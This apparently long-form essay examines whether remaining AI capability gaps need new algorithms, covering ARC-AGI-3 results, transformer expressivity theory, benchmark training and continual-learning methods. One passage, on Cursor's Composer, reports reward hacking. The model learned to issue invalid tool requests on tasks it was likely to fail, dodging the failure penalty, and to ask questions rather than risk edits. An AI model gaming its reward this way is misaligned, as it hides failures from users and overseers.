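The comparison with people is unusually thorough. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They saw each game only once, had one attempt at it, and received the same information as the models. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two people beat each one, not that a typical person can beat them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. In one game, 12 of the 14 players failed. ARC Prize also removed or revised games that proved too difficult, so the collection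 is somewhat easier for people than a random set of new games would be.

The change of harness made a large difference, but with Astra's reasoning preserved, its score stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level of effort. A faulty answer key is less of a worry than in mathematics, because the game itself determines whether a level is complete. ARC Prize changed the scoring rule to compare each player with the median of the people who completed a level, instead of the second-best person. Together with a higher cap on level scores, this raised results by only half a percentage point.

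The transcripts are the best evidence that Astra learned the rules. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. One note listed the lengths to which it would extend or retract several coloured mechanisms. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, while random search would have needed far more.

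ARC Prize published one score for each combination of harness and effort, so there are no straightforward repeats. Results from other models partly make up for this. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard listed 100 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to the news site Paktechstan's account of ARC Prize's results for the year, the best scores on the standard harness were apparently lower, at 81.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 for GPT-6.2.

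We can be fairly confident that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games as efficiently as a typical adult. The evidence doesn't justify the same confidence about unfamiliar environments in general. ARC Prize stresses that its games are deterministic, with fixed rules and definite goals, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. A good next test would have Astra and people who can keep notes play a private set of games in a format that no company could have trained for, some with random events or changing goals. If Astra did much worse than the people, its success on ARC-AGI-3 would look more like familiarity with that kind of game.

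## Telling whether a gap needs a new algorithm

A failure that persists after all those checks is probably a real gap, but its cause is still unknown. A model that can't plan may be too small, or its training may have included too few examples of planning or rewarded something else. Its harness may also delete notes it needs. An evaluator has good reason to suspect the architecture or the learning rule only after ruling out these simpler explanations.

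### Five causes and their tests

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor harness | Give the same model a tool, a better memory or more room to reason | The failure disappears without any training |
| Too little scale | Compare models of several sizes, all trained by the same method | Failures become steadily rarer as models grow |
| Missing data | Train on examples of the ability, then test on cases unlike them | The improvement carries over to the new cases |
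| Wrong objective | Keep the architecture and the data, but change the reward | The failure disappears with the new reward |
| Limit in the architecture or learning rule | Look for a proof that the design can't succeed | The proof applies to the whole system, and the failure survives the other four tests |

The harness is the first thing to check because it is easy to test. Suppose a model answers only 50 of 100 word problems correctly, but 90 with a calculator. It evidently understood most of the problems but made arithmetic mistakes. The model itself still can't do the arithmetic reliably, but a calculator is a short program, so the remedy is small. Such aids can also become part of the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that ARC Prize expects the best harness ideas to be built into models, because chain-of-thought reasoning also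 began as an outside technique.

A trend across model sizes can mislead when a task is scored all or nothing. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it finishes the task in about 1 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step it finishes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent. The total score can stay near zero while the model improves a lot, so counting correct steps is a better measure.

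The training objective can cause a gap. If a model gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", it does best by always guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If the model stops making things up after this change to the reward, its architecture wasn't the cause.

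Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes a 1997 experiment in which the design did matter. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers. The networks could copy some new even numbers, but they failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14, for example. Adding units or layers didn't help. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input for the last digit was always 0 during training. Gradient descent can't adjust a weight whose input is always 0, and the last output learned to stay off.

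A small change to the network could have fixed this. If the network had to use the same weights for every digit, whatever it learned about the other digits would apply to the last one too. More scale would never have helped, but training on odd numbers would also have worked.

### A proven limit and its remedy

Theorists have found a more important limit of transformers. Suppose a person is given five numbered cups in a row and a long list of instructions, each of which rearranges all five. They can find a cup's final position by writing down the arrangement after each instruction, but a transformer that has to answer immediately can't write down these intermediate arrangements.

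*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about this. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, then in a single pass it can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each gate needs the previous one's output. Most theorists believe that such circuits cannot follow the cups through arbitrarily long lists.

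Written steps remove the limit. If the number of steps may grow as a polynomial in the input's length, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> for an input of length *n*, then a transformer with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time:

$$\text{one pass}\subseteq\mathsf{TC}^0,\qquad\text{polynomially many written steps}=\mathsf{P}$$

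A layer processes all positions at the same time, but it needs the previous layer's output, so a network with 50 layers can do only about 50 steps in sequence. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on it using all 50 layers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that about *T* written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with *T* gates:

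1. Number the gates so that each one comes after the gates that feed into it.
2. At each step, use attention to look up the two values that the next gate needs, either in the input or among the tokens already written.
3. Compute the gate's output in the rest of the network.
4. Write that output as the next token, so that later steps can look it up.

A handful of steps isn't enough, because ten yes-or-no steps have only 1,024 possible outcomes, and a shallow circuit can check them all at once and keep the consistent one. According to the theory, a model therefore gains no extra power if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A thousand steps have about 10<sup>301</sup> possible outcomes, too many to check this way. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that many problems may need a number of steps proportional to the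 input's length.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the mathematical equivalent of the cup problem. The networks solved it well with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five positions. To test whether the steps helped merely by providing more information during training, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. Those networks still couldn't solve the task well.

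The limit has three qualifications. First, it depends on a conjecture, since nobody has proved that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than P. Theorists have proved some other limits without any conjecture, such as that a transformer with fixed-precision numbers can't tell in one pass whether a long enough string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Second, the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length. A network could combine the cup instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and get through 1,000 of them in ten rounds, so the theorem doesn't rule out success at that length for a model with 50 layers. Third, a proof that the right weights exist doesn't show that training will find them.

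Even so, the example shows that a proven limit doesn't always need a large remedy. Language models already took their own output as input, so having them write out steps required no change to the architecture. Developers had to get models to write useful steps, but worked examples in the prompt were a start, and the reinforcement learning that later improved the steps takes a few dozen lines of code. Other limits may need larger remedies, but anyone judging a limit should check whether a theorem about one part of a system still applies to the whole system.

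### Two old lists of missing ingredients

For most gaps, no theorem shows that a new algorithm is needed, so it helps to look at what happened to earlier gaps. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues listed abilities they thought neural networks lacked. Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A DeepMind network practised for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96 per cent of the professional's score, but still needed far more practice.

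Lake and colleagues left open whether people are born with the missing abilities or learn them, and didn't claim that engineers had to build them in by hand. But they doubted that larger datasets, richer tasks and more computing power would be enough, because gradient descent adjusts weights and can't explore different architectures. Marcus was more definite in 2018, when he listed ten limits of deep learning and argued that reaching AGI would require other techniques alongside it.

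The two lists contain eighteen items, or sixteen after merging two pairs that overlap. The verdicts in the table are judgements, and a reasonable critic could change several of them. The transformer arrived a year after the first list, so for the items on that list, scaling also relied on one new architecture, which is short to describe.

| Item | Named by | Standing in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
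| Building new ideas from known parts; hierarchical structure | Both | Closed by scaling | Models write long programs and understand nested sentences |
| Intuitive psychology | Lake | Closed by scaling, in text | Models can follow the goals and false beliefs of characters in a story |
| Learning-to-learn | Lake | Closed by scaling, within a context | Models can use a new word after reading its definition |
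| Open-ended inference | Marcus | Closed by scaling | Models draw everyday conclusions that a text leaves unstated |
| Use of prior knowledge | Marcus | Closed by scaling | Models pick up physics from text and can apply it to a new problem |
| Planning with a model of the world | Lake | Closed by a small addition, in part | Written reasoning helps, but large schedules still cause trouble |
| Fast approximations to slow reasoning | Lake | Closed by a small addition | Developers can train a model to give immediately the answers it once had to reason out |
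| Cause and effect | Both | Closed only on the benchmark | GPT-6 Astra works out rules by experiment, but in small games without chance events |
| Transfer to unfamiliar situations | Marcus | Closed only on the benchmark | Claude Opus 5 improved much less on private games than on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Intuitive physics | Lake | Open | Models do well in text, but less well with images |
| Inner drive to explore | Lake | Open | Developers still choose most of the goals and rewards |
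| Need for large amounts of data | Marcus | Open | Training still takes trillions of tokens |
| Reliance on a stable world | Marcus | Open | The weights stay fixed after release |
| Answers that users can't fully trust | Marcus | Open | Models still answer some easy questions inconsistently |
| Lack of transparency | Marcus | Open, but not an ability | Nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights |
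| Difficulty of engineering | Marcus | Open, but not an ability | Developers can't guarantee how a model will behave |

Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. Chatbots now give sensible answers to these questions, but the questions have been public for years, so new ones of the same kind would be a better test. Current products also often combine a language model with program interpreters and search tools, which Marcus could fairly count as techniques other than deep learning.

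Two of the sixteen items aren't abilities. Of the other fourteen, seven have closed at least in part, and none of the seven needed a large or intricate mechanism. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of another success, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. Seven small remedies out of seven would give the next gap an 8 in 9 chance of having one too. But the seven aren't independent. Training on more text closed five of them, and reasoning training mostly accounts for the other two. Counting these two kinds of training as two successes in two trials lowers the estimate to 3 in 4.

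Even that is probably too high, because the easiest gaps tend to close first. The remaining ones are still open after eight to ten years of effort and a huge increase in scale. The record is better evidence that critics underestimate simple methods than that the remaining gaps will have simple fixes.

### The history of the ARC puzzles

Chollet designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, for which we have dated scores, to measure how well a system handles tasks it has never seen rather than how much it has memorised. He thought language models mostly applied patterns from their training and could not work out a new method on the spot. Before reasoning models came out, he told Patel that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing so much attention to language models.

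| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 2024 | o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | Up to 32% | – |
| December 2024 | Preview of o3 | 75.7% | – |
| December 2024 | The same, with 172 times the computation | 87.5% | – |
| 2025 | Winner of the ARC Prize contest | – | 24.03% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | Over 90% |
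| December 2026 | Winner of the ARC Prize contest | – | 91.25% |

These systems didn't all face the same set of puzzles or the same limits on hardware, so small differences in the table mean little.

Models grew much larger between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but the ARC-AGI score rose by only five points, which supports Chollet's claim that something was missing. According to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, the older models couldn't have matched o3 just by using more computation. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason before it answered. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

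That adaptation was expensive at first. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. If cost rose in proportion to computation, the more expensive setting cost about $2,900 per puzzle. By July 2026, Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, described the cost per puzzle as negligible. A simple remedy can therefore be impractical for a year or two.

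Chollet expected ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, to be much harder for o3. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports his forecast that o3 would score under 30 per cent, while a smart person would score over 95. But programs soon did well on this version too. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest, four teams passed 85 per cent with programs that run without an internet connection.

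Methods other than language models can also make progress on these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network, which searches for a short program that reproduces a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. The two methods evidently solve partly different puzzles, so it would be a mistake to treat either one as all that is missing.

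Chollet's opinion has changed with the evidence, which is easy to miss. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated an old remark of his about OpenAI that was already years out of date. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in spring 2026, when the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, he said rapid improvement there would be real progress towards AGI. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which meets that description. But Chollet also holds that a true AGI wouldn't need people to prepare it for particular tasks.

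### Training for the test

Sceptics can object that companies close such gaps by training models on the same type of test, without the models ever gaining the general ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives them some evidence, stating that OpenAI trained the o3 preview on the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the scores come from other puzzles, but puzzles of the same type can share tricks.

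Practice isn't a problem in itself, because students also work through old exams. What matters is how far the improvement carries over, and researchers can check this in several ways:

1. *Change details that shouldn't matter.* Marcus describes a network that had mastered the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. In another study, sixteen systems answered questions about a passage with an average accuracy of 75 per cent, which fell to 36 when researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence.
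2. *Change the goal.* Lake and colleagues suggest asking a Frostbite player to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little. Someone who understands the game can do this with little or no further practice.
3. *Use a new format.* Suppose training raises a model's score from 20 to 80 per cent on familiar puzzles, and from 20 to 35 on private puzzles that need the same ability but look different. Only a quarter of the improvement has carried over.
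4. *Leave the practice material out.* Train two copies of a model, one with puzzles of the test's type and one without, then compare them on the new format.

Models have beaten each version of ARC faster than the last, as we would expect if they were becoming more general. But companies have also become quicker at producing training data for a new format, which could have the same effect.

A model's score on the day a new test format comes out may be the most informative, because no one has yet been able to train for it. The near-zero first-day scores on ARC-AGI-3 support the sceptics, even if the harness partly caused them. If the next format is equally new, no harder for people, and lets models keep their reasoning, a first-day score of 50 per cent would be hard to explain by training for the test. Another score near zero would suggest that much of the earlier progress was specific to the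 earlier formats.

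## A worked case: learning after deployment

Researchers name learning on the job more often than any other gap in current AI. GPT-5, whose weights are frozen, scored zero for long-term memory storage. Models adapt to their context all the time, so "AI can't learn" is too vague to test. A more precise claim is that current systems don't make lasting improvements at a job by doing it for weeks while keeping the abilities they had before.

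### Whether practice helps

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested part of this claim. Models played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, with the chance to learn from their mistakes. They didn't improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below expert human players. People can need dozens of playthroughs to master the game, so 30 should be enough for some progress.

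Scores have risen a lot since then. Epoch AI reports that, as of GPT-6 Astra's release, frontier models can beat the median human on average. In October it added that Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has now banned. A high average isn't evidence of learning, because Astra may have played well from the first game. To detect learning, researchers have to compare a model's early games with its later ones.

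*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, did find improvement over time. Five models worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours, and their average score *S* after *t* hours closely followed the curve

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here *S*<sub>max</sub> is the ceiling, *t*<sub>mid</sub> is the time a model takes to reach half of it, and β controls how steep the curve is. For Claude Opus 4.8, these are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93. Its score therefore rises from about 30 per cent after one hour to 51 per cent after twelve, and never exceeds 55 per cent. Some of the gain may come from working longer on the same task. A person also writes a better report in twelve hours than in one, without becoming a better writer.

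*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner comparison, in which the same system runs twice on a series of tasks, once with the memory it has built up and once with that memory wiped before each task. If the system scores 70 per cent on the fortieth task with its memory and 62 per cent without it, experience has raised its score by eight percentage points.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

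Developers could keep a model learning after release by continuing to train it, but ordinary training damages what it already knows. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, with a penalty of (*w* − 2)² on task A and (*w* − 6)² on task B. Training on A sets *w* to 2. Developers then train on B alone, and each step moves *w* halfway to 6, so it goes to 4, 5 and 5.5. The penalty on B falls from 16 to 0.25, while the penalty on A rises from 0 to 12.25. Each update depends only on the penalty for B, so the rising penalty on A doesn't slow the change in *w*.

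No value of *w* suits both tasks, but training overwrites old knowledge even when some setting of the weights would suit both. If we add a second weight *v* that affects only task B, A still needs *w* = 2 and B needs *w* + *v* = 6. Setting *w* = 2 and *v* = 4 would satisfy both. However, if training on B starts from *w* = 2 and *v* = 0, it changes both weights equally and stops at *w* = 4 and *v* = 2. B then has no penalty, but A has a penalty of 4.

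There are two simple ways to prevent this. One is replay, which mixes examples of A into the training on B. The penalty is then zero only at *w* = 2 and *v* = 4, and training moves towards those values. The other is to freeze *w*, so that training can change only *v*. Replay requires the old training data, which outsiders rarely have. Freezing requires developers to know which of a model's billions of weights its old abilities depend on.

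Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of earlier learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

The brain seems to use something like both remedies. According to complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus records each episode in a small, largely separate group of neurons, so a new memory disturbs few old ones. During sleep, the hippocampus replays episodes to the slower-learning cortex. Zador and colleagues add that sleep helps the brain discard information it probably won't need.

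Zador and colleagues think AI needs a similar division of labour. They regard long contexts and searchable notes as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". They assume that learning has to change the weights, but the coverage claim is about what a system can do, wherever it stores its experience.

### Longer contexts and written notes

A longer context is the remedy that changes least, because it leaves the learning algorithm as it is. Transformer reports that several models can hold one to two million tokens, and that two million is about 25 novels. New employees often need six months to become useful. An employee who hears and reads 9,000 words an hour, eight hours a day, would take in about 9 million words in that time, or 12 million tokens. Even a two-million-token context would have to grow about sixfold to hold the words alone, and much more to hold everything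 the employee sees.

A context window is limited in size, and models often perform worse as it fills up, even well below the official limit. Its contents also disappear when the session ends.

Written notes last longer. The harness saves notes or old transcripts in files or a database, and a search program later puts the relevant ones into the context. This is called retrieval. A basic version takes perhaps a few hundred lines of code, and commercial chatbots already use retrieval to remember facts about their users.

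New notes don't overwrite old ones, but the search program may stop finding an old note once thousands of newer ones compete with it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting". Irrelevant notes can also do harm. *When Memories Get Good* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2.5 kept mentioning a note about an apple where it didn't belong, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that notes will become much more useful as models improve, without any theoretical breakthrough.

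### Memory designs written by a model

Programmers usually decide by hand what a system should write down and how it should search its notes. Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026), in *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, had a model do this instead. Their method, ALMA, works like this:

1. Start with an archive that contains only an empty template for a memory program.
2. Pick up to five earlier designs, favouring those that scored well and that the method has seldom picked before.
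3. Have GPT-5 study their results, propose improvements and write the code for new designs.
4. Test each new design with a small model, GPT-5-nano, and have GPT-5 repair any errors, up to three times.
5. Add the design and its results to the archive, then repeat.

After 11 rounds, the archive held 43 designs. Xiong and colleagues tested the best ones on four kinds of text-based game, including household tasks and dungeon exploration.

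| Memory | Average success with GPT-5-nano | Average success with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.1% |
| Retrieval of similar past attempts | 8.6% | 48.6% |
| Best other hand-made design | 7.7% | 46.5% |
| ALMA's designs | 12.3% | 53.9% |

The gain of 12.8 percentage points with GPT-5-mini is impressive for a method that doesn't change the model's weights. But simple retrieval produced 7.5 of those points, and one hand-made design beat ALMA's on a puzzle game, by 38.0 to 33.3 per cent. In the main tests, the system stopped adding to its memory before the test began, so those results measure how well it used a fixed set of experiences. In a smaller test on unfamiliar household tasks, where the system could update its memory, ALMA's design scored 84.1 per cent and beat the hand-made ones.

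ALMA's search program is short, but it produced a different memory design for each kind of game. Some designs stored the locations of objects and the layout of rooms, while others stored a library of strategies. If every new job needs a new design, the product has to include the search program. That would still be one ingredient rather than forty, provided the search works outside games, where success is harder to score.

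### Changing the weights a little

The most common way to limit the damage from new training is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition might be the product of two thin matrices with 8 × 4,096 numbers each, which together have 0.4 per cent as many numbers as the original. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models forget less with LoRA than with full training, but also learn less.

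Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for the weights that cause the forgetting. They froze one group at a time while training models on new material, such as Korean text, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting the old kind. In five of six settings, 31 to 51 per cent of the forgetting came from the output weights of tokens that were rare in the new text. The cause is a side effect of Adam, the update rule:

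1. A token that never appears in the new text is never the right answer, so every training step lowers its probability very slightly.
2. Adam divides each weight's push by the typical size of its recent pushes. A tiny push that always goes in the same direction therefore becomes nearly a full-sized step.
3. The divisor also includes a small constant ε, so a steady push of size *g* produces a fraction *g*/(*g* + ε) of a full step. With *g* = 10<sup>−7</sup> and the usual ε of 10<sup>−8</sup>, the fraction is 91 per cent.
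4. Raising ε to 10<sup>−4</sup> for the output weights alone reduces it to 0.1 per cent, so those tokens hardly move.

This change takes one line of code. In seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights, it removed 39 to 68 per cent of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, training on Korean raised the penalty on old text by 0.74 bits per token with the original ε and 0.44 with the higher one. The benefit depends on the new text lacking much of the old vocabulary. When the new text was ordinary English instructions, the change removed only 6 to 15 per cent of the forgetting.

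*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) takes a more general approach, called Subspace Tuning. Any weight matrix acts strongly on its input in some directions and hardly at all in others. Subspace Tuning freezes the strong directions, on the assumption that old abilities depend on them, and trains only the weak ones. In the two-weight example, this corresponds to guessing correctly that *w* is the weight to freeze. The researchers report that the method nearly eliminates forgetting in large models while protecting as much as 99 per cent of the directions. It probably needs only a few dozen lines of code on top of a standard matrix routine.

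But one round of training is much easier than the many that a career would require. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model four sets of 500 facts, one after another. By the end, the model had kept only 31 per cent of its recall of the first set. Each update also used up a constant share of the room the method had left for changes.

Weight updates also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented news events for the years 2030 to 2035, had one model write articles and questions about them, and trained other models on this material. Inc. Russia reports that the method raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on questions about the events to 73.7 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for one of the best alternatives. But the models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane. Searching a database worked better for those, so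 a practical system would probably use both methods.

A more speculative idea is to have the model edit its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights whose best edit raised its accuracy on maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Nobody had replicated the result by late November.

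### Weights that change at different speeds

Google researchers have tried building fast and slow learning into the architecture. Their December 2024 Titans design puts a small memory network beside a frozen main model. The small network adjusts its own weights during use, mainly in response to surprising input.

Nested Learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google published in 2025, extends this idea to a range of speeds by updating some parts of the network more often than others. One part might update every thousand tokens and another every million. The fast part can record what happened this morning, while the slow part keeps what has stayed useful. This resembles the division between hippocampus and cortex, but with more than two levels.

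The addition requires more than changing a constant because it affects both the architecture and the training method, but the principle can be stated briefly and the code could well stay under a thousand lines. The published tests used models with up to 1.3 billion weights, far smaller than commercial ones. The results are promising, but many architectures have looked good at that size and not advanced beyond it.

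### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

A system that learns for years can also lose plasticity, the capacity to learn new things. For example, a model might still know fifty languages but need ten times as much practice to learn the next one. This differs from forgetting, where a model loses its French while it learns German. Replay may fix forgetting without fixing the loss of plasticity.

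Plasticity declines because training uses up the variety in a network's random starting weights. Some units stop responding to any input, so they get no signal that could adjust them. Others become near copies of each other. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces both forgetting and the loss of plasticity to the way each update changes the model's other predictions. The updates cause forgetting immediately, and over longer periods they also reshape the network so that later learning signals have less effect.

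Sutton's group at the University of Alberta demonstrated the problem with a long series of tasks in which a network had to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the two-thousandth. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small routine to ordinary training:

1. Keep a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the next layer.
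2. Every so often, pick the least useful unit that has been in place long enough to prove itself.
3. Give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that the network's answers don't suddenly change.

The routine takes a few dozen lines of code, and it kept the group's networks able to learn, but those networks were tiny compared with a language model. The method also isn't designed to preserve old knowledge. It could even make forgetting worse, because a unit that seems useless this month may support a skill the system needs once a year.

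| Remedy | What it adds | Largest trial | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Mostly engineering | Commercial models, up to about 2 million tokens | That a model can use months of experience as well as it uses an hour's |
| Notes and retrieval | A few hundred lines | Commercial products | That notes can replace practice |
| Learned memory designs | A search program and one design per kind of task | GPT-5-mini in text-based games | That the search works on real jobs |
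| Restricted weight updates | From one line to a few dozen | 12 billion weights, for the change to Adam | That old skills survive hundreds of updates |
| Nested Learning | A new architecture, perhaps under a thousand lines | 1.3 billion weights | That it works in a large commercial model |
| Continual backpropagation | A few dozen lines | Small networks | That it also prevents forgetting |

The line counts are rough estimates.

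### Whether learning must return to the weights

In June 2025, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that wouldn't be solved within a few years. A year later, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he described the opposing view, which he attributes to the leading AI companies. In this view, training on millions of tasks might teach models to learn so well within a session that they never need to change their weights afterwards. The high cost of that training wouldn't matter much, because companies would pay it once and spread it over billions of sessions.

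Patel gives three main reasons for doubting this. First, the model's working memory grows with every token it keeps, so a single context can't hold the experience of millions of users. Second, people compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them apply it to new situations. Third, companies waste their most valuable data. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power goes to running models for users. If the models could learn from this use, it would reveal the mistakes they make in real jobs.

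The third reason is the strongest, but it doesn't require a model that learns continually, because a company could collect the same data and use it to train the next model. The first reason applies to a context that keeps everything, but a system with good notes could be selective about what it keeps. The second reason would be decisive if it held for machines, but finding out whether it does would take an experiment.

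In his best-known argument, made on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone, fails, and writes notes on what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries. Nobody would expect a chain of such students to produce a saxophonist. The example works well for skills that people can't put into words, but less well for office jobs, where a model already has most of the skills and mainly lacks facts about the company, its customers and its past decisions. An experienced accountant who joins a new firm can learn a lot from a good handover document.

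Others think the problem will largely be solved without dedicated work. In August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom Transformer also quotes, called continual learning a distraction and expects scaling alone to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

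Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed disagree with most of this. They founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only learn approximations and has to keep updating them. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but he estimates that language models cover only about a quarter of intelligence. If he is right about both, the remedy for this gap is simple but the coverage claim is false. But his "quarter" isn't a measurement, and his optimism about forgetting goes well beyond the published tests of continual backpropagation.

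An experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would give four copies of one model the same job for three months. The first would keep no memory, the second would keep notes, the third would have a very long context, and the fourth would also train on each day's work. Every week, blind judges would score new work from each copy, and researchers would retest its old skills. If the second copy did as well as the fourth, Patel would be wrong about that kind of job. If the fourth pulled further ahead each month, he would have a strong case.

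### Products whose weights change with use

At least one widely used model already learns from its users by updating its weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor updates Composer, a model that writes and edits software. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for signs of decline and releases it to users if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours.

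In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are small, but they come from a real product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* puts a later version, Composer 2.5, at 1.04 trillion weights, so Cursor can at least train models of that size.

The reward was harder to get right than the update rule. At first, Cursor discarded any attempt that included an invalid tool request. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Reward rules like these count towards the length of the algorithm, and a model that learned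 many different jobs might need many of them.

Composer learns what works for its users on average, although Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations. It doesn't learn one customer's taste over several months, which is what Patel wanted from his video-editing assistant. The start-up Engram aims more directly at this. It says on its website, "Our models are always training" (quoted in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*), but this describes its approach and isn't a test result.

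There is no clear public evidence that any leading general-purpose model does the same. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model as of early December 2026, though he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. Neither model seems to update its weights from individual users' sessions, although the companies could be privately testing systems that do. Zador and colleagues also write in an October 2026 draft that most deployed systems don't learn from experience once training ends.

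Companies have good reasons to keep weights fixed, so fixed weights don't prove that the algorithm is missing. Malicious users could teach a model to be racist, for example. Stephanie Chan (2025), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that many methods for evaluating models and making them safe assume that the model stays the same. If its weights changed every day, a safety test from Monday might no longer apply on Friday.

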